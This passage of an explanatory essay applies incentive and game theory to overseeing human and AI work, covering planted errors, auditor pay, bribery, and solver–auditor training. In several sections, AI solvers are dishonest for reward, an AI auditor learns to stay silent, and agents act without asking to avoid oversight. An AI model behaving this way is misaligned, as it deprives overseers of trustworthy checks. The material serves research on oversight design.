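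Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. In their model, an AI proposes a label for each item and is wrong with probability p. A human annotator reviews the label with effort e, which the designer cannot see. In the simplest version, e is also the probability that the annotator corrects an error, and the effort costs e²/2. If the designer pays R for each correct label, the annotator gets on average

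R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

The annotator's best choice is e = pR, up to a maximum of 1. Correcting 80% of errors takes effort that costs the annotator only 0.32, but to induce that effort the designer must pay 0.8/p per correct label. That is 8 when the AI gets one label in ten wrong, 80 when it gets one in a hundred wrong, and 800 when it gets one in a thousand wrong.

The pay is so high because annotators earn money for every correct label, including those the AI supplied. The AI supplied nearly all of them, so an annotator who does nothing collects almost the full amount.

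Yin and colleagues also considered every payment rule that depends only on which labels are correct and never pays less for more correct ones. Under these rules, the pay needed to sustain effort still grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the lower bound on that pay grows much more slowly than it does for a fixed payment per label. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the pay needed to prevent shirking.

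The result depends on pay never falling below zero. Suppose the AI is wrong on one label in a thousand, and the designer could instead fine the annotator 800 for each missed error. The annotator would again correct 80% of errors. The average fine would be 0.16 per label, so a wage of 0.48 per label would cover the fine and the effort. This is Becker's rare, large penalty, and it has the usual weakness that few annotators could pay 800.

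It also helps if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, as the Wharton summary recommends. Suppose the AI mislabels 1% of items, but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of them. The error rate on those items is 10%, so the designer can pay 8 for each correct label there and nothing extra on the rest. This costs about a hundredth as much as paying 80 for every correct label.

Bonuses for careful review have some effect on people. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. However, people completed fewer tasks, and the bonuses could make them rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were. An overseer rewarded for finding mistakes may start to see them in correct work.

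### Planting errors for the overseer to find

If the agent makes too few errors to keep an overseer alert, the designer can add some. Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, final version 2012) explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting either a match or a mismatch, he will report whichever earns the bonus without counting. With a flat wage, he has no reason to count.

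In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

#### How many errors to plant

The same approach works for the reviewer of coding repairs. Suppose, as before, that a check costs 3, catches 90% of fakes and wrongly fails 15% of honest repairs. The model's own fakes are so rare that the reviewer can ignore them. The company plants fakes in a share ρ of the jobs, pays the reviewer a bonus R for flagging each planted fake, and charges a penalty F for flagging each honest repair.

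The reviewer can check, approve everything or flag everything. On average, each job then brings

checking: 0.9ρR − 0.15(1 − ρ)F − 3

approving everything: 0

flagging everything: ρR − (1 − ρ)F

The smallest bonus and penalty that make checking at least as good as both alternatives satisfy

**ρR = (1 − ρ)F = 3/(0.9 − 0.15) = 4**

As in the basic condition for honesty, the cost of checking is divided by the difference between the failure rates of bad and good work. With a bonus of 40, the company must plant fakes in 10% of jobs and charge about 4.4 for each false accusation. A bonus of 80 lowers the required share of fakes to 5%, and a bonus of 400 lowers it to 1%.

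The penalty for false accusations is essential because, without it, a reviewer facing a bonus of 40 and a planting rate of 10% would average 4 per job by flagging everything, but only 0.6 by checking. To apply the penalty, the company must know that the flagged repair was good. If it knows this for only one job in ten, it must charge 40 for each false accusation it can prove.

If the reviewer cannot pay a penalty, the company can instead pay about 4.4 for each good repair the reviewer approves. The incentives stay the same, but average pay rises from 3 to 7 per job, because a reviewer who approves everything unread now earns 4. Rahman's contract also pays a monitor who reports work without checking. In its main example, monitoring costs 1 and is always accurate, and the monitor receives 2 on average. If the worker works 99% of the time, the monitor earns about 1 for confirming the work and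 100 for spotting shirking that the owner secretly requested.

#### Test items for annotators

Employers have long mixed items with known answers into annotators' work. Rahman gives the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, where images of known quality are mixed in with the others. But ordinary test items stop working when an AI assists the annotator and also gets them right, because the annotator can earn full marks by copying its answer. The limit that Yin and colleagues proved still applies in that case.

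Yin and colleagues therefore propose "sentinel" tasks, on which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and each correct answer to one earns a bonus of b, a risk-neutral annotator chooses an effort of ρb, however reliable the AI is. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 16, the annotator corrects 80% of errors, and the average bonus is 0.64 per task. Achieving the same correction rate by paying for accuracy would cost about 800 per task if the AI is wrong once in a thousand tasks.

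In tests on data from an opinion survey and a protein study, a version of this method achieved the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. These figures assume that annotators respond to pay as the model predicts. The method has yet to show such savings with real annotators, who may not work out the best level of effort.

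#### Keeping the plants hidden

An overseer who can recognise planted errors will look only for those. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors either by altering the AI's output by hand, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes, or by reusing real mistakes that earlier annotators corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as planted, but a very reliable AI makes few of them. VeriLLM sends tests and live work to its overseers in the same format, so they cannot tell which is which.

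Overseers can also recognise a planted error by its source. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, considers blockchain systems that accept results unless someone challenges them. If only certain operators plant mistakes, overseers may check only those operators' work. Planted mistakes also cause losses. In Rahman's example, the owner loses output whenever a worker shirks on request. Rahman suggests asking the worker to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. But an overseer who is paid for noticing socks may watch only for those and not check the work.

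Landis suggests hiding rewards in honest work, where only a proper search would find them. If the average reward is at least as large as the cost of the search, searching is worthwhile even when the agent never cheats. The overseer must produce the hidden item to collect the reward, so the reward gives no reason to accuse anyone. It is difficult to hide the item where an overseer can find it only by doing the whole check.

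All of this assumes that the designer knows the right answers to the planted items. On a blockchain with no trusted authority, there may be nobody to provide them. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine planted items with payments that depend on how the overseers' reports compare with one another.

### Bounties and vigilant pay

A designer may instead pay for vigilance in general and take the money back when the overseer misses something. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares this with payment per catch in a proposed market for AI regulation. The government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private auditors to show that they meet the targets.

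Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A high-quality auditor earns 1 less than a low-quality one but detects unsafe development with probability 0.6, while a low-quality auditor never detects it. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding how safely to work. Under "bounty" incentives, the government pays auditors for catching unsafe companies. Under "vigilant" incentives, it pays all auditors but takes the payment back from those that miss unsafe behaviour.

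With a payment of 1.2, the auditor's average payoffs are:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. A good auditor deters unsafe work and so has nobody to catch, which means it never earns a bounty. With vigilant incentives, the good auditor keeps its payment and the poor one loses it. Investing in quality then pays if the payment g satisfies

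**g > (cost of quality)/(1 − p²)**

where p is the low-quality auditor's detection rate. The rate is squared because two companies compete, and an auditor keeps its payment only if it catches both when both are unsafe. With p at zero, any payment above 1 is enough.

Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, the auditors did not invest in quality and the companies behaved as if there were no auditors. With vigilant incentives, many auditors invested in the cases where society would benefit from safer work, and more companies worked safely. Some auditors still became lax when companies were used to working safely, which allowed unsafe work to return.

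A bounty of 1.2 is too small even when companies are always unsafe, because a good auditor then earns only 0.72 from it on average, less than the cost of quality. A larger bounty would fix that, but an auditor whose clients have become safe would still earn nothing from it.

Vigilant incentives also depend on companies noticing the auditor's quality. If companies are safe whoever audits them, the first row applies, and the low-quality auditor gets 1.2 while the high-quality one gets 0.2, which is the verifier's dilemma again. The scheme works when companies misbehave under a low-quality auditor, because this gives the government a reason to take the payment back.

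The model also assumes that the government always finds out about the misconduct. If the government discovers only one miss in ten, a low-quality auditor keeps nine payments in ten, and the payment must exceed 10 instead of 1. A government with so little information might do better to plant violations than to wait to discover real ones.

Bova and colleagues warn that bounties could lead auditors to fake or exaggerate violations, especially when companies are safe. Their model does not include such false accusations. Vigilant pay does not rule them out either, because an auditor who accuses every company never misses a violation and so never loses its payment. Both schemes would need a further penalty for false accusations.

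### Overseers who take bribes

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security (2024)* distinguishes lazy overseers, who report without checking, from malicious ones, who check and then misreport what they found. A bribe can turn a diligent overseer into a malicious one. If a supplier stands to lose 40 when a reviewer exposes a fake repair, it will pay up to 40 for the reviewer's silence.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers enough to make honesty attractive, and monitoring them. Let w be the enforcer's pay, v what the enforcer could earn elsewhere, b the bribe and m the probability that the employer discovers it. Suppose an enforcer who is found out loses both the job and the bribe. Refusing the bribe is then at least as good as taking it when

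**m(w − v) ≥ (1 − m)b**

With a bribe of 40 and a discovery rate of 10%, the extra pay at stake must be at least 360. This can be spread over many jobs. A reviewer who earns 3 more per job than elsewhere and expects another 120 jobs has 360 to lose. A reviewer about to retire has almost no extra pay left to lose, so the employer may need to hold back some pay until retirement, for example as a pension.

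Large penalties for the agent make it more expensive to keep reviewers honest. If the company follows Becker's advice and checks rarely but charges 4,000 for a fake, the supplier can offer a bribe of up to 4,000, and the reviewer must have 36,000 at stake. The company may end up spending the money it saves on checks to keep its reviewers honest.

High pay that does not depend on the verdict gives a reviewer no reason to accuse anyone falsely, but it also gives no reason to check unless the employer can detect laziness. Planted fakes that include an offer of a bribe can reveal both laziness and willingness to take bribes. Rahman describes police departments that set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would demand protection money.

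#### Sharing the fine with the overseer

Becker and Stigler also proposed giving enforcers a share of the compensation that offenders pay. An enforcer who receives the whole fine for reporting an offence has no reason to accept a smaller bribe, but may invent offences to collect the fines.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, analysed enforcers who can take a bribe from a guilty person, frame an innocent one, or extort money by threatening to frame someone. In their example, offenders face an 11% chance of a fine of 10,000, which deters anyone who would gain less than 1,100 from the offence. If enforcers take bribes of 7,000 instead, the expected cost of offending falls to 770. Innocent people also face a 3.3% chance of paying 7,000 to avoid a false charge, an expected cost of 231. Offending therefore costs only 539 more than staying innocent, down from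 1,100.

Let f be the fine for the offence and r the enforcer's reward for reporting it. The reward is large enough to prevent bribery when

r ≥ f − (probability of discovering a bribe) × (the two parties' fines for bribery)

But the enforcer has no reason to frame anyone only if

r ≤ (probability of discovering a frame-up) × (fine for framing)/(1 − that probability)

In the coding example, suppose the supplier faces a fine of 40 for a fake repair and another 40 for bribery, while the reviewer faces a fine of 100 for either bribery or framing. Suppose also that the company discovers each kind of corruption 10% of the time. The reward must then be at least 26 to prevent bribery, but any reward above about 11 makes framing profitable, so no reward prevents both.

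Polinsky and Shavell proved that the best reward is either the highest that still deters framing or the lowest that deters bribery. They also found that the state should not punish extortion. Punishment may fail to stop extortion and only increase what innocent people pay, or it may lead enforcers to frame people instead, which is worse.

The company could close the gap by discovering 21% of either the bribes or the frame-ups, because a single reward could then prevent both. It could discover more frame-ups by mixing in repairs it already knows to be sound. But a reviewer who wrongly fails 15 sound repairs in 100 by honest mistake would look like one who is framing suppliers. If the company already knew that 21% of the sound repairs were sound, a fine of 100 for each wrongful failure it discovered would cost this honest reviewer an average of about 3.15 per sound repair, more than the cost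 of the check.

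## Training the checked model and its auditor together

If the reviewer is also an AI model, the designer can train it with rewards and penalties, just like the model it checks. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the two together in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where they call the checked model the solver and the reviewer the auditor.

In the main experiment, the solver receives a programming problem and either writes a program or abstains. The auditor then reads the program and either accepts it or flags it as wrong. To flag it, the auditor writes a test that a correct program would pass but this one should fail.

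### The designer's values and the training rewards

Agarwal and colleagues assign each outcome a value to the designer, and treat the numbers more as a ranking than as exact amounts.

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, flagged | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not flagged | −1.0 |

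These values measure how well the pair is doing, but neither model trains on them directly. If the solver trained on them, it would earn 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught and only 0.1 for abstaining, so training with a vigilant auditor would encourage it to submit bad programs instead of abstaining. The designer therefore needs a second table of training rewards, chosen only to produce behaviour that scores well on the first. In the default version, the solver gets 1 for a correct program, −1 for an error that the auditor catches, and 0.1 for abstaining.

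### The equilibrium

In the simplest version of the theory, the solver's answer is either honest or dishonest, and the auditor decides whether to order an audit, which always reveals the truth. Let x be the probability that the answer is honest and y the probability of an audit. The training rewards are:

- r_A, which the solver gets if an audit finds its answer honest or if there is no audit
- r_M, the lower amount it gets if an audit exposes it
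- Ω, the extra reward that dishonesty brings with or without an audit, for example because human raters like confident answers
- r_catch, the auditor's reward for exposing a dishonest answer
- r_fp, the auditor's penalty for auditing an honest one
- r_audit, the auditor's cost for every audit

An honest solver always gets r_A. A dishonest one gets r_A + Ω without an audit and r_M + Ω with one. On average, honesty is better by

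**solver's margin = y(r_A − r_M) − Ω**

This is the basic condition for honesty again, with y as the detection rate, r_A − r_M as the sum of bonus and penalty, and Ω as the gain from cheating.

If the auditor does nothing, it earns nothing. If it orders an audit, it earns on average (1 − x)r_catch − x·r_fp − r_audit, which rearranges to

**auditor's margin = r_catch − r_audit − x(r_catch + r_fp)**

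In the mixed equilibrium both margins are zero, so

**x = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)**

**y = Ω/(r_A − r_M)**

With the payoffs of the original coding example (r_A = 25, r_M = −15, Ω = 10, r_catch = 12, r_audit = 3, r_fp = 0), the equilibrium is the same as before: the solver is honest 75% of the time and the auditor audits 25% of the time. As in the inspection game with human players, only a change in the auditor's rewards can make the solver more honest. Raising r_catch from 12 to 60 makes the solver honest 95% of the time. Raising r_fp, the penalty for auditing honest work, from 0 to 4 lowers the solver's honesty from 75% to 56%, because audits are then worthwhile only if the solver cheats more often.

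The designer would most like the solver to be honest without any audits. The next table lists the four states in which neither model randomises, and what each would require to be an equilibrium.

| State | Who gains by changing | Equilibrium only if |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, no audits | Auditor | r_catch ≤ r_audit |
| Dishonest, always audited | Solver | Ω ≥ r_A − r_M |
| Honest, always audited | Auditor | r_audit + r_fp ≤ 0 |
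| Honest, no audits | Solver | Ω = 0 |

The condition in the last row contains none of the five amounts the designer controls. Without audits, the solver collects Ω and is never penalised, however large the penalty for being caught.

Real audits are also sometimes wrong, and honest solvers sometimes give wrong answers. Suppose that honest attempts are wrong 10% of the time, that dishonest ones are right 10% of the time, and that the judge who settles each audit condemns 90% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. The equilibrium audit rate then rises from 25% to about 42%. If r_catch is large enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the solver is always honest and the auditor always audits, because the judge condemns 22.5% of even an honest solver's answers and the auditor collects a reward each time. In that equilibrium, 60% of the condemned answers would be right.

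### Why training does not settle at the equilibrium

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that training with a widely studied family of learning rules does not reliably lead to mixed equilibria. A designer who would accept the mixed equilibrium therefore cannot count on such training to reach it. Under these rules, an equilibrium attracts learners from nearby only if each party has a single best reply there. In a mixed equilibrium both parties are indifferent between their options, so nothing pulls them back after a small disturbance.

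The two models would instead tend to cycle through the four states in the table above. *Agentic Markets* (2025) shows this in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Learners that start close to the mixed equilibrium spiral away from it. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) has a slightly more hopeful result, that learners can stay near some mixed equilibria without converging on them.

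A company releases the model as it stands when training stops, which could be at a bad point in the cycle even though average behaviour over a long run may be acceptable. The theorem does not strictly cover large language models, whose training differs from these idealised rules, so Agarwal and colleagues judge their models by measured behaviour rather than the formula.

### Changing the rewards during training

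Models change their behaviour gradually, which gives the designer time to react. If the auditor is becoming lax, the designer can switch to a payoff table that rewards it more for catches before the solver learns to exploit this. Agarwal and colleagues hoped that such adjustments would keep the pair close to the state with an honest solver and few audits, even though no fixed table makes that state an equilibrium.

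They wrote eight reward tables: the default and seven variations. One raises the credit for abstaining from 0.1 to 0.55. Another raises the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and lowers its penalty for a false accusation from 1 to 0.55. Training then repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. Choose one of the eight tables.
2. Train the solver under it for 75 steps of GRPO while the auditor stays fixed.
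3. Train the auditor for 75 steps under the same table while the solver stays fixed.
4. Test both models on new problems and calculate the average value to the designer.
5. Use the result to update the estimate of how good that table is.

The first step, choosing a payoff table, is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler with eight machines has to divide the plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Agarwal and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each table and picks the table with the highest score. Each score is drawn from a range centred on the table's estimated value, and the range is wider if the table has had few recent trials. Old results lose a tenth of their weight every round, because a table that suited the models early in training may not suit them later.

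The rewards have to change slowly enough for the models to adapt to each table. With total training held roughly constant, 40 long rounds produced better final models than 80 rounds, and 160 short rounds produced worse ones. Each schedule had only one run.

### The coding experiment

The solver and auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Before training, 61.9% of the solver's answers to the validation problems were wrong programs. The table lists the solver's rewards and final error rate for five versions of the training.

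| Version | Reward for a wrong program | Reward for abstaining | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards | −1.8 to −0.4 if caught, −0.55 to 0.35 if missed | 0.1 to 0.55 | 28.6% |
| Default table throughout | −1 if caught, 0.1 if missed | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Right-or-wrong rewards, with auditor | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Right-or-wrong rewards, no auditor | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Credit for abstaining, no auditor | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0% |

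Changing the rewards cut errors to less than half the rate of the best fixed table, apart from the version in the last row. The solver in that version made few mistakes because it abstained on 97.5% of the problems, and it solved only 1.5%. The payoffs alone do not explain why it abstained so often, because a credit of 0.1 makes abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 10%. GRPO's rescaling of rewards may have contributed. On a problem that the solver never gets right, rescaling can make the 0.1 advantage of abstaining count as much as a full point.

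The two versions with right-or-wrong rewards gave the solver no reason to abstain, so the default table is the more informative comparison. It failed because the auditor learned to stay silent, which it did 99.7% of the time by round 46. The auditor was never penalised for silence, but it lost 0.15 for a test that missed the bug, 1 for a false accusation and 2 for an unusable test. A missed error earned the solver 0.1, the same as abstaining, so once the auditor was silent the solver lost nothing by guessing instead of abstaining.

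#### What improved and what got worse

The successful solver mainly learned which problems to skip. When the experimenters prevented it from skipping any, its programs failed on 58% of the validation problems, hardly better than the other versions. Its programs failed on 86% of the problems it would normally have skipped.

The pattern was similar on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems not used in training. Wrong programs made up 56.75% of the solver's answers, compared with 84% after training with fixed right-or-wrong rewards and 85.25% for the original model. When it had to answer every problem, the solver failed 85% of the time, so it was no better at programming than before. When allowed to abstain, it did so much more often than the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and it solved fewer problems overall.

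The result on LiveCodeBench was worse than the original model's when scored by the designer's own values. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to abstention that no longer suited the harder problems. The table of values also contributes, because a caught error counts for 0.5 and an abstention for only 0.1. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, a wrong program is worth more on average than an abstention. A designer who wants fewer wrong programs, caught or not, should lower the value of a catch.

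The auditor contributed less to the final result than the solver. When the experimenters paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, using the last solver instead of the first raised the average value from 0.05 to 0.24. The auditor stopped improving after about round 22. The experimenters also let the solver revise its program after seeing the auditor's test, which fixed 10 wrong programs but broke 13 correct ones.

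#### Whether the controller mattered

It is less clear that the controller's choice of rewards made the difference. Its final estimates for the eight tables ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it used each table 8 to 11 times in 80 rounds. Rotating through the tables in a fixed order would have produced nearly the same mixture.

The mixture may have worked simply because its average was a better table than the default. Over the 80 rounds, the solver earned about 0.02 on average for a missed error and 0.17 for abstaining, whereas the default table gave 0.1 for both. The average table also gave the auditor a small penalty for staying silent about a wrong program. Training with this average held fixed would help show whether the rewards needed to vary.

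A reader of *alignment as equilibrium design*, one of the researchers' blog posts about the work, suggested another test, in which training reaches a good state and the rewards are then frozen to see whether the models drift away. Neither test appears in the paper. Each version in the main comparison also had only one run, which is weak evidence because chance alone decided how some of Bottman and Oblomkov's training runs ended.

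#### When nobody has the right answers

The coding experiment used the problems' own tests to decide which programs were correct. The same reader objected that many alignment methods already work well when answers can be checked reliably, and that the harder problem is getting good behaviour where nobody can check.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a partial answer, which they have not tested. A more expensive judge, such as a human or a debate between models, would review every flagged answer and a random share of the others. Neither model could tell in advance which answers the judge would see. Both models would be penalised if a missed error was discovered, so an auditor could not do well by staying silent. Unlike planting errors, this method requires no deliberate mistakes, but the verifier's dilemma returns if real errors are very rare.

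The share of random reviews determines how large the payoffs must be. If the auditor flags nothing and a perfect judge reviews 5% of answers, the solver's loss from being caught must be at least 20 times its gain from cheating. The designer must also count each randomly reviewed answer 20 times when estimating how well the pair is doing, because the judge sees every flagged answer and those would otherwise be heavily over-represented. An imperfect judge increases the required loss, and a bad auditor can reverse the solver's incentive by flagging right answers more often than wrong ones.

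### Giving both sides the same reward

The solver and auditor keep adapting to each other because their rewards conflict. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, remove most of the conflict. They leave an existing AI agent unchanged and add a layer that decides at each step whether to act or ask first. At the same moment, a human decides whether to trust or oversee the agent. The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

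#### Potential games

Their guarantees apply to potential games. Such a game has a single score for all parties, and whenever one party changes its own behaviour, its payoff rises or falls by exactly as much as the score. A party that improves its own payoff therefore also raises the score, so a series of these improvements cannot return to an earlier combination of behaviours.

The solver–auditor game cannot have such a score. If the solver is honest and the auditor does not audit, the solver gains by cheating. The auditor then gains by auditing, the solver gains by becoming honest again, and the auditor gains by stopping its audits. Both players are then back at their starting strategies, so the score would have to rise four times and return to its original value.

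The simplest way to create a potential game is to give both parties the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for every unsafe action, a small penalty whenever the agent asks and another small penalty whenever the human oversees.

#### The two theorems

By the first theorem, if an agent benefits from acting in a situation where it used to ask, the change cannot harm the human. In a potential game, each party's payoff is the shared score plus a remainder that its own behaviour does not affect, so if the agent gains from the change, the score has not fallen. The human's payoff changes by the same amount as the score, plus any change in the human's remainder. Overman and Bayati assume that this remainder does not fall when the agent asks less, which roughly means that the human does not benefit from being asked for its own sake.

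The second theorem covers the shared reward. If the two parties can avoid every unsafe action, then at least one way of doing so has the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing. Neither party can reduce that penalty by changing its own behaviour alone without allowing an unsafe action.

This does not mean that training will find the safe arrangement. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to unlock the door for everyone invited to a party by email, but it is unclear which emails count as invitations. Acting on a guess has an 80% chance of causing harm scored at −40, an average loss of 32. Asking and overseeing each cost 3. Leaving aside later steps, both parties receive the same payoff:

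| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −32 | −35 |
| Agent asks | −35 | −6 |

The game has two equilibria. In the better one, the agent asks and the human oversees; in the other, the agent acts without asking and the human trusts it. If the human never oversees, asking lowers the agent's payoff by 3 with no benefit, and if the agent never asks, overseeing does the same to the human's payoff. The agent gains by asking only if the human oversees more than about 9% of the time. Training can therefore lead to the worse equilibrium if the agent asks too rarely and the human oversees too rarely at the start.

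#### Tests with a grid and with language models

Overman and Bayati first tested the shared reward on a grid where an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal. They put lava across the route in three places. The human could recognise lava but did not know the way, so each correction was a random safe step. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both parties intervened on about half of the steps at first and 28% by the end, and the agent still reached the goal.

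The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as email, payments and smart locks. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the roles of agent and human. On new scenarios, the agent asked at 99% of the risky steps and the "human" oversaw nearly all of those steps. At safe steps, the agent asked 3.9% of the time and the "human" oversaw 2.7% of the time.

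Both models had instructions to ask or oversee when an action was risky or a request unclear, and they already did so at about 85% of risky steps before training. That is far above the 9% in the party example, so the experiment does not show what happens when the overseer is inattentive at first. A real person might also respond differently from a model trained on the same reward.

#### How much the shared reward assumes

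A designer can give two models the same reward but cannot set a human overseer's interests. Even between models, the guarantee depends on the agent gaining little privately from avoiding oversight. Suppose the agent gets an extra g whenever it acts without asking. On a single job this is still a potential game, but the assumption about the human's remainder fails, and the agent will act without asking whenever the loss to their shared reward is smaller than g. The first theorem therefore does not cover the ordinary case in which an agent gains from cheating.

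Overman and Bayati allow for small private rewards. If these never exceed κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. They tried this on the grid, with a penalty of 0.05 to the agent for asking and 0.5 to the human for overseeing. The agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, and the agent still avoided all the lava. The formula guarantees much less than this. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it limits the human's loss only to 200, four times the penalty for stepping into lava.

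## Deposits, forfeits and rewards for successful challenges

A designer who trains both a model and its auditor can give either of them any reward, but a customer who rents computing power from a stranger doesn't have that control. If the customer pays for answers from a large open model, the provider could run a smaller model, or store the weights at lower precision, and keep the savings. The answers would look much the same, and the customer may not have the hardware to check them. Training is no easier to check, because a company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model gets back a file of weights and can't see whether the provider skipped any steps.

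A cryptographic proof can show that the provider ran the right model, but producing one for a large language model can take tens of minutes per answer. Hiring two or three providers and comparing their answers doubles or triples the cost. A cheaper option is to take a deposit from the provider first and pay part of it to anyone who shows that the work was wrong.

### One job from deposit to forfeit

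Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, designed such a scheme for models whose weights are public. A job goes through these steps:

1. The model's owner publishes digital fingerprints of its weights and structure.
2. The provider puts down a deposit, runs the model, and returns the answer with a fingerprint of the input and output, so that it can't change either of them later.
3. During a fixed challenge period, anyone may recompute the answer. If nobody objects, the provider collects its fee.
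4. A challenger whose result differs by too much puts down a deposit of its own and opens a dispute. The provider splits the computation into parts and posts the intermediate results. The challenger names the first part that looks wrong, and the provider splits that part again, until only one operation is left, such as a single matrix multiplication.
5. A program checks that operation, or a committee recomputes it and votes. The loser forfeits its deposit, and a successful challenger receives a share.

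For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly halving the section of the computation under dispute located the disputed operation in 13 steps. During the dispute, the challenger did between 0.46 and 1.00 times the computation needed to run the model once. These measurements come from a prototype on an Ethereum test network, where no real money was at stake.

### What each party must stand to gain or lose

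Let S be the amount a provider forfeits when it loses a dispute, and g what it saves by running a cheaper model. As before, q is the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. Yao and colleagues assume that a cheat who is caught keeps the fee, so the forfeit has to do all the work, and the basic condition for honesty becomes

**S > g/(q − a)**

Suppose an honest run costs 10 and the smaller model costs 4, so that substituting the smaller model saves g = 6. One job in ten is checked, and checks reach the wrong verdict one time in ten, whether or not the run was honest. A dishonest run then forfeits the deposit with probability q = 0.09, and an honest run with probability a = 0.01. For honesty to be more profitable, the deposit S must exceed 6/(0.09 − 0.01) = 75.

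The challenger spends 10 on recomputing the answer and 2 on the dispute, and receives half the forfeit, S, if it wins. Challenging a fraudulent job pays if 0.9 × S/2 is more than 12, so S must exceed about 27. Five judges each spend 1 on a case and share a tenth of the forfeit, so S must exceed 50 to cover their costs. With these numbers, the provider's condition is the strictest of the three. The next table uses S = 100, a fee of 12 for the provider and a deposit of 10 for the challenger.

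| Party and choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Provider runs the right model | 12 − 10 − 1 = 1 |
| Provider runs the cheaper model | 12 − 4 − 9 = −1 |
| Challenger recomputes and disputes a fraudulent job | 45 − 12 = 33 |
| Challenger disputes an honest job without recomputing it | 5 − 2 − 9 = −6 |
| Judge hears a case and finds fraud | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The challenger's deposit stops blind challenges. Without it, a challenger would earn 3 on average by disputing honest jobs at random, because one such challenge in ten succeeds by mistake. Yao and colleagues leave these undeserved wins out of their formula, which does no harm as long as false alarms are very rare.

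Judges also need a fee when they clear the provider, and the formulas in TAO require only that it cover their costs. A fee of 1.5 would cover them, but judges would then earn more by convicting. A fee of 2 equals a judge's share of the forfeit, so judges earn the same for either verdict.

The payoff of 33 assumes that the challenger already knows which job is fraudulent. If only one job in a hundred is, a challenger who recomputes them all needs S to be above 2,200 to break even. This is the verifier's dilemma again. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, a company's proposal for checking AI agents' work, state the requirement as

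deposit > (cost of a challenge)/(probability of an error)

and argue that honesty is then an equilibrium, but no deposit meets this requirement when errors never occur. Shi and Joo themselves suggest paying some challengers to investigate regardless of profit. Yao and colleagues similarly add random audits, funded by customers' fees. In the example, most of the 10% checking rate would have to come from such audits.

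### When honest runs disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. On graphics processors (GPUs), the order depends partly on the hardware and software version. Two honest providers can therefore get slightly different numbers from the same model, and occasionally a different word in its output.

One solution is to make everyone use the same equipment. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that fixes the type of GPU, the software versions and the order of additions. In 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100s, every output matched to the last bit, and the restrictions slowed the model by about 2%. Results from an H100 and an older A100 never matched. Because the platform treats any difference as fraud, a hardware fault could cost an honest provider its deposit. The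 developers found mismatches caused by faulty memory and now require error-correcting memory.

Yao and colleagues instead allow results to differ within limits. They measured how far honest results differed across four types of GPU and set the limits at three times those differences. The system raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. They also tried to change a model's answer through many small alterations, each within the limits, and never succeeded. With looser limits, derived from worst-case rounding theory, up to 2.4% of such attacks on the Qwen model succeeded.

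#### Checking a training run

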